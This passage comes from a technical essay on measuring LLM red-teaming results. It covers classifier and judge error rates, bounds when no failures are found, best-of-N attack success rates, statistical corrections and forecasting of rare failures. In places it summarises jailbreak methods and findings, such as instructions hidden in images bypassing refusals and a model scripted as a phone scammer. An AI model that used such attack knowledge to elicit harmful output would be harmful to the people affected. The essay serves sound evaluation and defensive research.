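Even so, judges other than these three also have low recall. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), plain model judges had F1 scores from 0.07 to 0.58 on human-labelled replies from the StrongREJECT study, 21% of which were successful attacks. The judge with an F1 of 0.07 found only about 4% of the successful attacks, unless its flags were worse than random. The paper reports F1 because average error can hide this problem. On yes-or-no labels, a judge that never flagged anything would have an average error of only 0.21.

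Recall also depends on which replies are classified. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies in Gao's comparison, 88% of the original harmful replies in Eiras and colleagues' test, and only 56% of the successful attacks in the set that Wan and colleagues labelled. A red team therefore can't assume that a recall figure from a classifier's documentation applies to a new target.

### What "no failures found" supports

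Suppose a red team draws $n$ inputs at random, samples one output for each, and gets no flags. If the true chance of a flag is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 inputs and no flags, the team can be 95% confident that the flagged rate is below 0.1%.

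Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine such trials, says they should also ask how thoroughly the trials checked for side effects. The equivalent question for a red team is what share of the model's actual failures the classifier detects, which is its recall.

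Surveys for infectious disease have a way to include it. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* calculates the chance of a positive test with the same formula as the expected attack success rate. Since false positives can only add to the flags, the flagged rate is at least recall times the true rate $\alpha$, so

$$\alpha \le \frac{q}{\text{recall}}, \qquad \text{and with no flags the upper bound on } \alpha \text{ is about } \frac{3}{n \times \text{recall}}.$$

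For 3,000 inputs and a recall of 50%, the bound is 0.2%. With the 5.9% recall of Gao's smallest judge, it would be 1.7%.

The bound also holds if people correctly dismissed all of the classifier's flags as false. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, makes the equivalent assumption. Health workers follow up every positive result and rule out the false ones, so only the test's recall limits what a negative result can show.

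The recall in the formula must be the classifier's recall on the failures this target produces. If the target's only remaining failures are fake news stories and the classifier never flags fake news, the recall is zero and the formula gives no bound. The 3,000 results would be clean whether or not the target had written fake news.

The inputs also have to be independent draws. If the team sends 300 prompts ten times each, it has 3,000 outputs but only 300 independent prompts. In the worst case, a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, so the repeats add no information and the bound on the flagged rate is 1%.

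Finally, the bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. Perez and colleagues note that finding no failures on their random questions would be evidence of low risk only for questions of that kind. A chatbot that passes 3,000 small-talk questions may still fail when someone asks about explosives. Even if users asked the same kind of questions, a rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 unsafe replies in every million.

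### Why an adaptive search is different

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next input, so its inputs aren't independent and don't come from one fixed distribution. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. Greybox fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and build further inputs from them.

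Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimates designed for non-adaptive testing substantially understate the remaining risk in greybox fuzzing, where the search adapts as it runs. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search improves, so the next input is more likely to reveal it than the average earlier input was. An engineer who relied on the usual estimate might stop far too early, and could need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk.

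In red teaming, later inputs may be less informative than earlier ones. An attacker trained on inaccurate scores can move away from the failures the classifier misses, or settle on one question. If an attacker keeps asking about invisibility, as one did in Perez et al., 3,000 of its questions test much less than 3,000 varied ones would.

A strong adaptive attacker that finds no failures may be better evidence of safety than a random sample that finds none, but the $3/n$ bound doesn't measure how much better. To get a valid bound, the red team can stop training the attacker and draw $n$ new prompts from it independently. The bound then applies to prompts from that attacker.

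### Ways to find misses, and their costs

The simplest remedy, which Perez and colleagues suggest, is to lower the threshold and have people check the additional flags. In the thousand-output example, reading 140 more outputs recovered only half of the missed failures. This method works for failures that scored just below the original threshold, but it does little to find a kind of harm that the classifier scores near zero.

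Another option is to label a random sample of the unflagged outputs. This can reveal any kind of miss that the labellers can recognise, and it gives an estimate of recall, but it takes a lot of labelling when misses are rare. A random 100 of the 865 unflagged outputs in the example would contain about one miss on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. To rule out a miss rate above one in 10,000 unflagged outputs with 95% confidence, a team would have to read about 30,000 of them and find none unsafe, which would take 500 hours at one minute each.

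Better classifiers also make misses harder to find. In Wan and colleagues' fully labelled set, one in 48 replies that the HarmBench classifier passed was a successful attack, compared with one in 325 for Llama Guard 3. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes labelling unflagged outputs as "prohibitively inefficient", because the vast majority are refusals or other harmless text.

Teams can reduce how much they read by choosing which outputs to review. In Wan and colleagues' set, reading only the replies that at least one surrogate flagged would have found most of the successes with about an eighth of the work. Casper and colleagues grouped a target model's outputs by the model's internal activations and sampled evenly from each group, so that common kinds of output didn't crowd out rare ones. Both methods can still leave out some of the classifier's misses, so they work best alongside a small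 random sample.

Audits that include unflagged outputs have found that judges both miss harmful replies and wrongly flag safe ones. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged ten. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but this divides the misses by all 270 replies. Its precision figure implies that about 195 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful replies. By contrast, the judge in *SARSteer* (2025), which tests models that take audio input, missed only 3 of 186 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. The first paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds and the second treats them as upper bounds, which neither could have justified by reading only flagged replies.

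Some audits are too small to estimate a classifier's miss rate precisely. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author checked the first 29 of 300 conversation turns that a detector had not flagged. Even if a random sample of 29 contained no misses, the miss rate among unflagged turns could be as high as 10%, and these 29 weren't a random sample. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts reports of AI security incidents into categories, gives a better idea of how much checking is needed. Its reviewers checked 323 classifications to measure precision and 1,200 incidents to measure recall.

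Open-ended human testing can find harms that both the classifier and the automated search miss, because people read the replies themselves and can notice something nobody had defined as a failure. It is slow and expensive, and it doesn't give a failure rate, since people don't choose their attacks at random. But people and programs seem to try different kinds of questions. Perez and colleagues' classifier rated 36% of the human-written questions as offensive, compared with 2.3% of the randomly generated ones.

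Human testers also miss some failures. Ganguli and colleagues tested their models informally inside the company and found successful types of attack that their crowdworkers' data didn't contain. They also saw no attempts by the crowdworkers to get malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. The researchers think other uses of the model went unexplored because the crowdworkers had been asked to attack an AI assistant.

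## Failure rates, comparisons and corrections

A red team with an imperfect classifier should expect to report a failure rate that differs from the true rate, $\alpha$. By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected rate is

$$R = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The two kinds of mistake cancel when $R=\alpha$, which happens at

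$$\alpha = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}.$$

For the classifier in the thousand-output example, the measured and true failure rates are equal at $0.05/(0.05+0.10)$, or one third. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. For example, a true rate of 10% is measured as 13.5%, and a true rate of 80% as 73%.

This need not spoil a comparison. If the classifier makes the same errors on two targets, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

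$$R_1 - R_2 = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2).$$

The example classifier would shrink every true gap in failure rate to 85% of its size but still rank the targets correctly. A red team that only wants to know which of two models is safer could accept this, but it has to check that the classifier's error rates are the same for both.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The judge nevertheless reports 46% for one target and 60% for the other. These error rates produce the result:

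| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported failure rate | 46% | 60% |

When half of the outputs are unsafe, accuracy is the average of TPR and $1-\text{FPR}$, so a judge has 80% accuracy whenever its TPR exceeds its FPR by 0.6. The reported failure rate is the average of TPR and FPR, which then equals $\text{TPR}-0.3$. Since TPR can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, a judge with 80% accuracy could produce any failure rate from 30% to 70% for these targets. Publishing the judge's accuracy on each target would not show how far each reported rate is from the true rate of 50%.

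*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which an automatic judge exaggerated the difference in failure rates. Beyer and colleagues read the results for 313 harmful requests off a chart. The judge's labels gave failure rates of about 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. The original researchers also had people check the results, and the human labels gave rates of 8% and 10%, a gap that chance could easily explain ($p \approx 0.38$). The judge had overstated o1's failure rate by 4.5 percentage points and Claude's by 11.1. Beyer and colleagues say the original paper's conclusions still hold because they also rested on larger internal tests.

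Beyer and colleagues then compared two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT classifier, on 5,269,564 replies from 25 models under ten attacks. The HarmBench classifier gave higher success rates, as they expected, because StrongREJECT defines success more strictly. The gap varied with the attack and the model, so the choice of judge could change their rankings. It reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, and differed considerably even among four models built from the same base model, Mistral 7B. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate for any of the models.

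Some causes of judges' unequal errors are known. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks can also cause unequal errors. An attack that adds a string of nonsense characters may confuse the target model into making things up, and common judges tend to flag such replies. In one study, the judge flagged replies that consisted only of a marker for unknown text or for the end of the text.

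If a judge's error rates differ between models, its errors can reverse the models' ranking. In another case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge scored an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%, respectively. Wan and colleagues' surrogates also ranked two Llama models in opposite orders.

### One try or the best of 392

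A comparison can also fail with a perfect judge, because "attack success rate" refers to several different quantities. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures were computed differently. For GCG, the target gave one reply to each finished attack prompt. For Generation Exploitation, the target gave eight replies to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. A scoring model then picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 replies, and the attack counted as successful if the judge flagged that reply.

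If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 tries succeed at least once 60% of the time, and 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates from different numbers of tries to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, using the intermediate prompts it generates.

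Two targets can have the same average success rate for a single try but different best-of-many rates, even with equal numbers of tries. Suppose one target always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while another has an independent 10% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request. A single try succeeds 10% of the time against both. After 50 tries per request, the first target has still failed on 10% of the requests and the second on about 99.5%.

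*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the spread of these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. For large numbers of tries $N$, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $a$ means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, and for those requests extra tries help slowly. With $a=1$ and $b=9$, the average is 10% and 50 tries succeed on about 85% of requests. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the average is also 10%, but 50 tries succeed on only about 37%.

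Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated the experiment by Huang and colleagues with 49 replies for every request at every setting. The settings mostly changed how the successes were spread across requests. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because many requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance.

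Chouldechova and colleagues also examined how much elaborate attacks add to plain repetition. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but had tried the unmodified requests only once. With one try, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, at least one try succeeded for 83% of them. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the best jailbreak had scored 88% and most of the others less than 60%.

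The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The 83% is also a weak estimate of how often the model fails. If a judge wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe replies, and its errors were independent, a model that never failed would still show an 83% failure rate after 50 tries. However, the jailbreaks had about as many chances to be wrongly flagged, so the result is still a strong reason not to compare 50 tries of a jailbreak with a single plain request.

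Rates can also differ in what the attacker is allowed to choose. Suppose a red team has ten requests and three attacks. The first attack works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 3 to 6, and the third on 7 and 8.

| Quantity called "attack success rate" | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over all attacks and requests | 33% |
| Best single attack, used for every request | 40% |
| Any attack works on the request | 80% |

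Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "Top-1" for both of the last two. The 40% may also be too high for new requests, because the team picked the best attack after seeing the results on these ten. Testing that attack on new requests would remove this bias.

A judge can affect the comparison by ending attempts early. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if an attack stops at the first reply the judge flags, that judge also determines which replies a second judge can assess. Regrading the stored replies with a better judge then doesn't give the rate that judge would have found if it had decided when to stop, since an attack that ended on a mistakenly flagged reply might have gone on to a real success.

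### Noise from small tests and small settings

Most public sets of harmful requests contain between 100 and 500 requests, and researchers often use fewer. Beyer and colleagues list published experiments that used 40, 50, 100 and 159. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, even if the judge makes no errors and the target always gives the same reply to a given request.

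They also show how much minor technical choices affect an attack's success rate. They ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings for the chat template (the formatting around a message), the filter for permitted characters and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. On an older Llama model, failing to account for one invisible space at the start of the reply lowered the rate from 91% to 63%. Correcting for the judge's mistakes wouldn't remove any of these differences, because the technical choices change what the target says or which prompts the attack finds.

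Beyer and colleagues also give arguments for small tests and flawed measures. Small tests use few resources, which lets researchers try more ideas, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a very large effect. Other fields have made rapid progress with flawed measures. These points are fair for a new attack that succeeds nearly every time, but they are less helpful for choosing between two models whose reported rates are five percentage points apart.

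### The same scan with another evaluator

Companies increasingly test models with vulnerability scanners, programs that send a standard collection of attacks and report a success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research (2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner. About 82% of its built-in evaluators are rules, such as searches for particular words. The team ran 25 categories of attack against three target models, collecting about 23,000 replies. They graded the same replies with Garak's evaluators and with Grok-4.1, a general-purpose model acting as a judge.

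The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category designed to make the target support false claims, they disagreed on 97% of replies, so the reported rate depended almost entirely on the choice of evaluator.

To find out which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the replies in the 22 categories with more detailed instructions. Garak's evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies and Grok on 89%. Garak's evaluators did particularly badly on requests for malware, where they agreed on 21% of replies, compared with Grok's 95%. But they did slightly or clearly better than Grok in four categories, and the best combination of the two replaced only 17 of Garak's 22 evaluators.

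The paper says the choice of evaluator can move a reported rate by up to 33 percentage points either way. It calculates this range by adding and subtracting the share of replies on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. A rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction. If half went each way, they would cancel and the rate wouldn't move, although a third of the verdicts would still be in dispute.

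The verifier is itself a model judge. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and the verifier matched those labels on 93%, with ten false positives and four misses. That is accurate enough to show that a rule with 21% agreement is broken, but an error rate of about 7% is too high to measure small differences between judges reliably.

### Solving for the true rate

A red team that knows its classifier's error rates can run the expected-rate formula backwards. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ gives

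$$\alpha = \frac{R-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For the thousand outputs, the corrected rate is $(0.135-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.10$, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for model judges.

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) applies it to attacks on Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes spoken input. The judge flagged 76.7% of 520 replies. On a sample of 120, a human annotator labelled 99 replies as successful attacks, and the judge had flagged 86 of these and 2 of the 21 others. The corrected rate is therefore

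$$\frac{0.767-0.095}{0.869-0.095} \approx 0.87,$$

with an approximate range of 0.83 to 0.95. The judge had made the attack look weaker than it was.

The false-positive rate was estimated from only 21 safe replies, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The corrected rate stays between 82% and 88% across that range, because most of the replies were unsafe and there were few chances for a false positive.

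The same uncertainty would ruin the estimate for a target that rarely fails. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, so the example classifier flags 5.85% of outputs, and the red team has estimated the false-positive rate from 180 safe outputs, nine of which the classifier flagged. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%, which puts the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to about 4%. At the upper end of the false-positive range, the correction formula gives a negative number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues set negative results to zero.

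The correction also has to use error rates for the unit that the red team counts. If the team samples ten outputs per request and counts any flag as a success, a classifier's 5% false-positive rate per output becomes 40% per request, so using 5% in the formula would leave most of the false successes uncorrected. Measuring error rates per request takes more reading, because a reviewer can stop at the first unsafe output but has to read all ten to call a request safe.

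### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the classifier's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the same correction. In the thousand-output example, two thirds of the flags are correct, so the corrected rate is $0.135 \times 0.667 = 0.09$. This is below the true rate of 0.10 because it leaves out the ten failures the classifier missed.

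In general, this method gives TPR times the true rate. Gao's comparison of four judges shows how far off that can be.

| Judge | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 3% | 45% |

The correction works well for the first judge, which misses very little, but barely helps with the last one, whose few flags are mostly right. In the audio experiment, it would have wrongly lowered the rate from 77% to 75%.

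Multiplying by precision is practical because people only have to read flagged outputs. The adjusted rates can also rank attacks correctly if the classifier misses the same share of real failures for each attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged outputs, so one can't tell from their data whether that share was the same for the attacks they compared.

### Error rates that don't carry over

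The Rogan–Gladen estimator takes error rates measured on one set of outputs and applies them to another. This is safe if only the mix of safe and unsafe outputs has changed. It isn't safe after a search that has learned to produce false positives. If the search has raised the classifier's false-positive rate from 5% to 8%, a reported 13.5% means that the true rate is

$$\frac{0.135-0.08}{0.90-0.08} \approx 0.067.$$

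A team that still used the old 5% would report 10%, half as much again as the truth.

The correction also magnifies errors when the classifier is poor, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is small. Dividing by a difference of 0.85 makes any error in the numerator only slightly larger. A judge that is right 57% of the time on a balanced set, like the average judge in Schwinn and colleagues' experiment, has a difference of 0.14, which makes the error about seven times as large. If TPR equals FPR, the reported rate contains no information about the true rate, and the formula divides by zero.

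### A few human labels and many automatic ones

A red team can measure how far the classifier's reported rate is off instead of estimating its error rates. Suppose people label a random 200 of the thousand outputs and find 20 unsafe (10%), while the classifier flags 27 of the same 200 (13.5%). On this sample, the classifier's rate is 3.5 percentage points too high. The classifier also flags 108 of the other 800 outputs (13.5%). Subtracting 3.5 points gives an estimated unsafe rate of 10%.

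This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version. With $s_j$ for the human label, $v_j$ for the classifier's verdict (1 for a flag and 0 otherwise), $L$ labelled outputs and $U$ unlabelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} v_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(s_j-\lambda v_j).$$

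$\lambda$ controls how much the automatic verdicts count. At $\lambda=1$, the formula does the subtraction just described, and at $\lambda=0$ it uses only the human labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is badly biased, because the verdicts enter once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A poor choice of $\lambda$ only makes the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to minimize the estimate's variance.

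The Rogan–Gladen estimator has its own variance formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues use. With $n$ automatic verdicts, $m_1$ outputs that people labelled unsafe and $m_0$ that they labelled safe, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

The table compares these methods on the thousand outputs, using the same 200 human labels each time. The margin is for a 95% confidence interval around the 10% estimate.

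| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.6 |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | ±4.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ (about 0.52) | ±3.1 |

With this classifier, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a simple average of the 200 human labels. More than half of its uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out which combinations of error rates and true rate make the correction worthwhile. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels for whichever class adds more uncertainty.

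With 200 human labels, the best prediction-powered estimate is as precise as an estimate from about 360 human labels alone. Adding more automatic verdicts could raise that figure to at most about 450, because the classifier's verdicts only partly match the truth.

A less accurate judge saves far fewer human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, on about 55,000 human comparisons. Its predictions matched human preferences 68% of the time. If both answers are equally likely to win and the errors are symmetrical, a judge with that accuracy can make 200 human labels as informative as at most about 230, however many comparisons it judges. To address this, the paper trains a second classifier to find comparisons where GPT-5.2's prediction is likely to match the human preference.

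### Which labels can a team reuse?

Labels are expensive, so a red team would like to reuse them across models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the Rogan–Gladen estimator allows this if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Prediction-powered inference requires labels on replies from the model under test.

Suppose the 200 labels come from an older version of the target that failed 30% of the time. The example classifier would have reported 30.5% for that version, half a percentage point too high. Subtracting half a point from the new version's 13.5% gives 13%, but the true rate is 10%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives 10%, since the classifier's error rates haven't changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues claim that their estimator stays unbiased in cases like this, where the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from different distributions, and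 that other methods don't.

That advantage disappears if the error rates themselves differ, as they did for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A red team that has trained an attacker against the classifier should expect them to differ, so it needs new labels on the attacker's results whichever estimator it uses. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice, because it is more precise and requires no assumptions about the error rates.

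Fresh labels solve only part of the problem while the attacker is still learning. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of these methods to AI evaluation assume that the team fixed its sampling scheme in advance. Recent extensions let the team choose which outputs to label as results come in, or which models to compare next. But an attacker that keeps changing its prompts also changes the failure rate, so the team should stop training the attacker before estimating that rate, as it would for the $3/n$ bound.

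### More judges in place of labels

A panel of judges is cheaper than a panel of people, and it works very well in the best case, when the judges make their mistakes independently. If three such judges each have the error rates from the thousand-output example and decide by majority vote, the panel's recall is 97% and its false-positive rate is 0.7%, so it would report a rate of 10.4% for the thousand outputs. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel would report 13.5%, the same as a single judge.

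The usual measure of where a panel lies between these extremes is its effective number of independent judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges of people's preferences were worth 3.5 independent ones. Two of its judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't eliminate it.

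Neither paper tested judges of safety, but red teaming studies have found similar results. Schwinn and colleagues averaged several judges' scores on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and found no clear relation between the averages and human ratings of harm. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with their verifier 88% of the time, compared with 89% for Grok alone. The two weaker judges outvoted Grok on some replies it had judged correctly.

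Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement, because when two judges disagree, at least one is wrong by any single criterion. Erez and colleagues used disagreement to find the attack categories that needed a better evaluator. A red team can also use it to decide which outputs people should label, but if people label only the disputed outputs, the sample is no longer random and the estimates above no longer hold. The team can instead label every disputed output and a random one-twentieth of the rest, then count each label from the second group twenty times.

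## What a set of failures shows

After a search, people can read every flagged output and throw out the false positives. This leaves a list of inputs from the found set, each with at least one reply that is unsafe by the true criterion. Red teams and developers use such lists to support claims of very different strength, most of which need evidence from outside the list.

### "The model can fail in this way"

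One confirmed unsafe reply is enough to show that a system can fail. The red team doesn't need a failure rate, a random sample of inputs or an accurate classifier, because a person has read the reply. But the reply must come from the system the claim is about. A prompt that drew an unsafe reply from a test copy without the product's filters doesn't yet show that the product can fail.

Sometimes a red team only needs to show that a failure is possible. In one test, Microsoft's red team got a language model to play a scammer and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept for automated scams, and a success rate would have added little.

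In other cases the claim is true but nearly uninformative. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Jones and colleagues add that optimising inputs to search for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice. A red team should therefore also report how many queries the failure took, what access the attacker had, and how often the same input fails when repeated.

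### "It fails for this reason"

A list of failures has no comparison group. If 30% of the failing prompts mention a weapon, the red team can't interpret that figure without knowing what share of the other prompts also mention one, and a team that stores only the failing prompts can't find out. A shared feature may also come from the attacker. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, one attacker kept using the word "invisible" in its questions because it had learned to repeat itself.

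Failures can also share a feature because of the classifier that flagged them. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on web text after removing every document that Google's Perspective classifier scored above 0.05 for toxicity. Of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues found that mentions of identity groups were especially common among the classifier's false positives, so this pattern is at least as much evidence about Perspective's errors as about whether the model tends to insult gay people.

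A red team can support a claim about what causes a failure by changing one feature of an input and keeping the rest the same. Microsoft's team found that a model that reads both text and images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. This suggests that the model's safeguards are weaker for images, provided that the team tried both versions often enough to rule out chance. The team attributed the failure to insufficient safety training, and the developer can test that explanation by adding more training and repeating the comparison.

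### "It fails this often in use"

A failure rate in use depends on what users send. If $u(x)$ is the share of user messages that are $x$, and $p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ gets an unsafe reply, the rate is

$$\sum_x u(x)\,p(x).$$

A search measures the same sum with its own probabilities, $\pi(x)$, in place of $u(x)$. For example, a chatbot might fail on 30% of manipulative prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A red team that sends it 800 manipulative prompts and 200 ordinary ones will see about 240 failures, a rate of 24%. If only one user message in 1,000 is manipulative, the rate in use is $0.001 \times 0.3 + 0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.13%. More than three quarters of the failures in use come from ordinary messages, but the red team probably found no failures of that kind.

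Bullwinkel and colleagues also worry more about those failures. They think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user wasn't looking for it.

In principle, the team can correct for the difference by weighting each failure by $u(x)/\pi(x)$, adding up the weights and dividing by the total number of attempts. Manipulative prompts made up 80% of the search but make up 0.1% of use, so each of the 240 failures counts as 0.00125 of a failure. Together they add 0.03 percentage points to the estimate. A failure on an ordinary prompt would count as about five. The estimate would be 0.03% if the search found no such failures and about 0.53% if it found one. It cannot come close to the true 0.13%, because the team sent too few ordinary prompts.

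To compute the weights, the team also needs to know both $\pi(x)$ and $u(x)$. Training the attacker keeps changing $\pi(x)$. A developer can estimate $u(x)$ from a trial with real users, but $u(x)$ can change overnight if someone posts a working jailbreak on a forum.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A test on the right kind of inputs will still be much smaller than the deployment, so it will miss the rarest and most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues found a way to estimate how dangerous those are. They draw queries at random, measure each one's elicitation probability, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. If $p_n$ is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ queries, their method assumes that for large $n$

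$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve.

For example, suppose the curve gives a one-in-a-million chance that the worst of 100 queries works, and a one-in-10,000 chance for the worst of 1,000. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. It should be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. Even if the worst query in a test of 1,000 almost never works, the test therefore predicts that a deployment 100 times larger will include one that works about 1.7% of the time.

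Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with Claude models from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller test based on sampled replies, they predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time, and were right three times out of four.

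The method assumes that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ, though they point out that real attackers may adapt to the model. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a larger forecast would take millions of queries. Prompts from a trained attacker can't be used in the fit, because they aren't a random sample of user queries.

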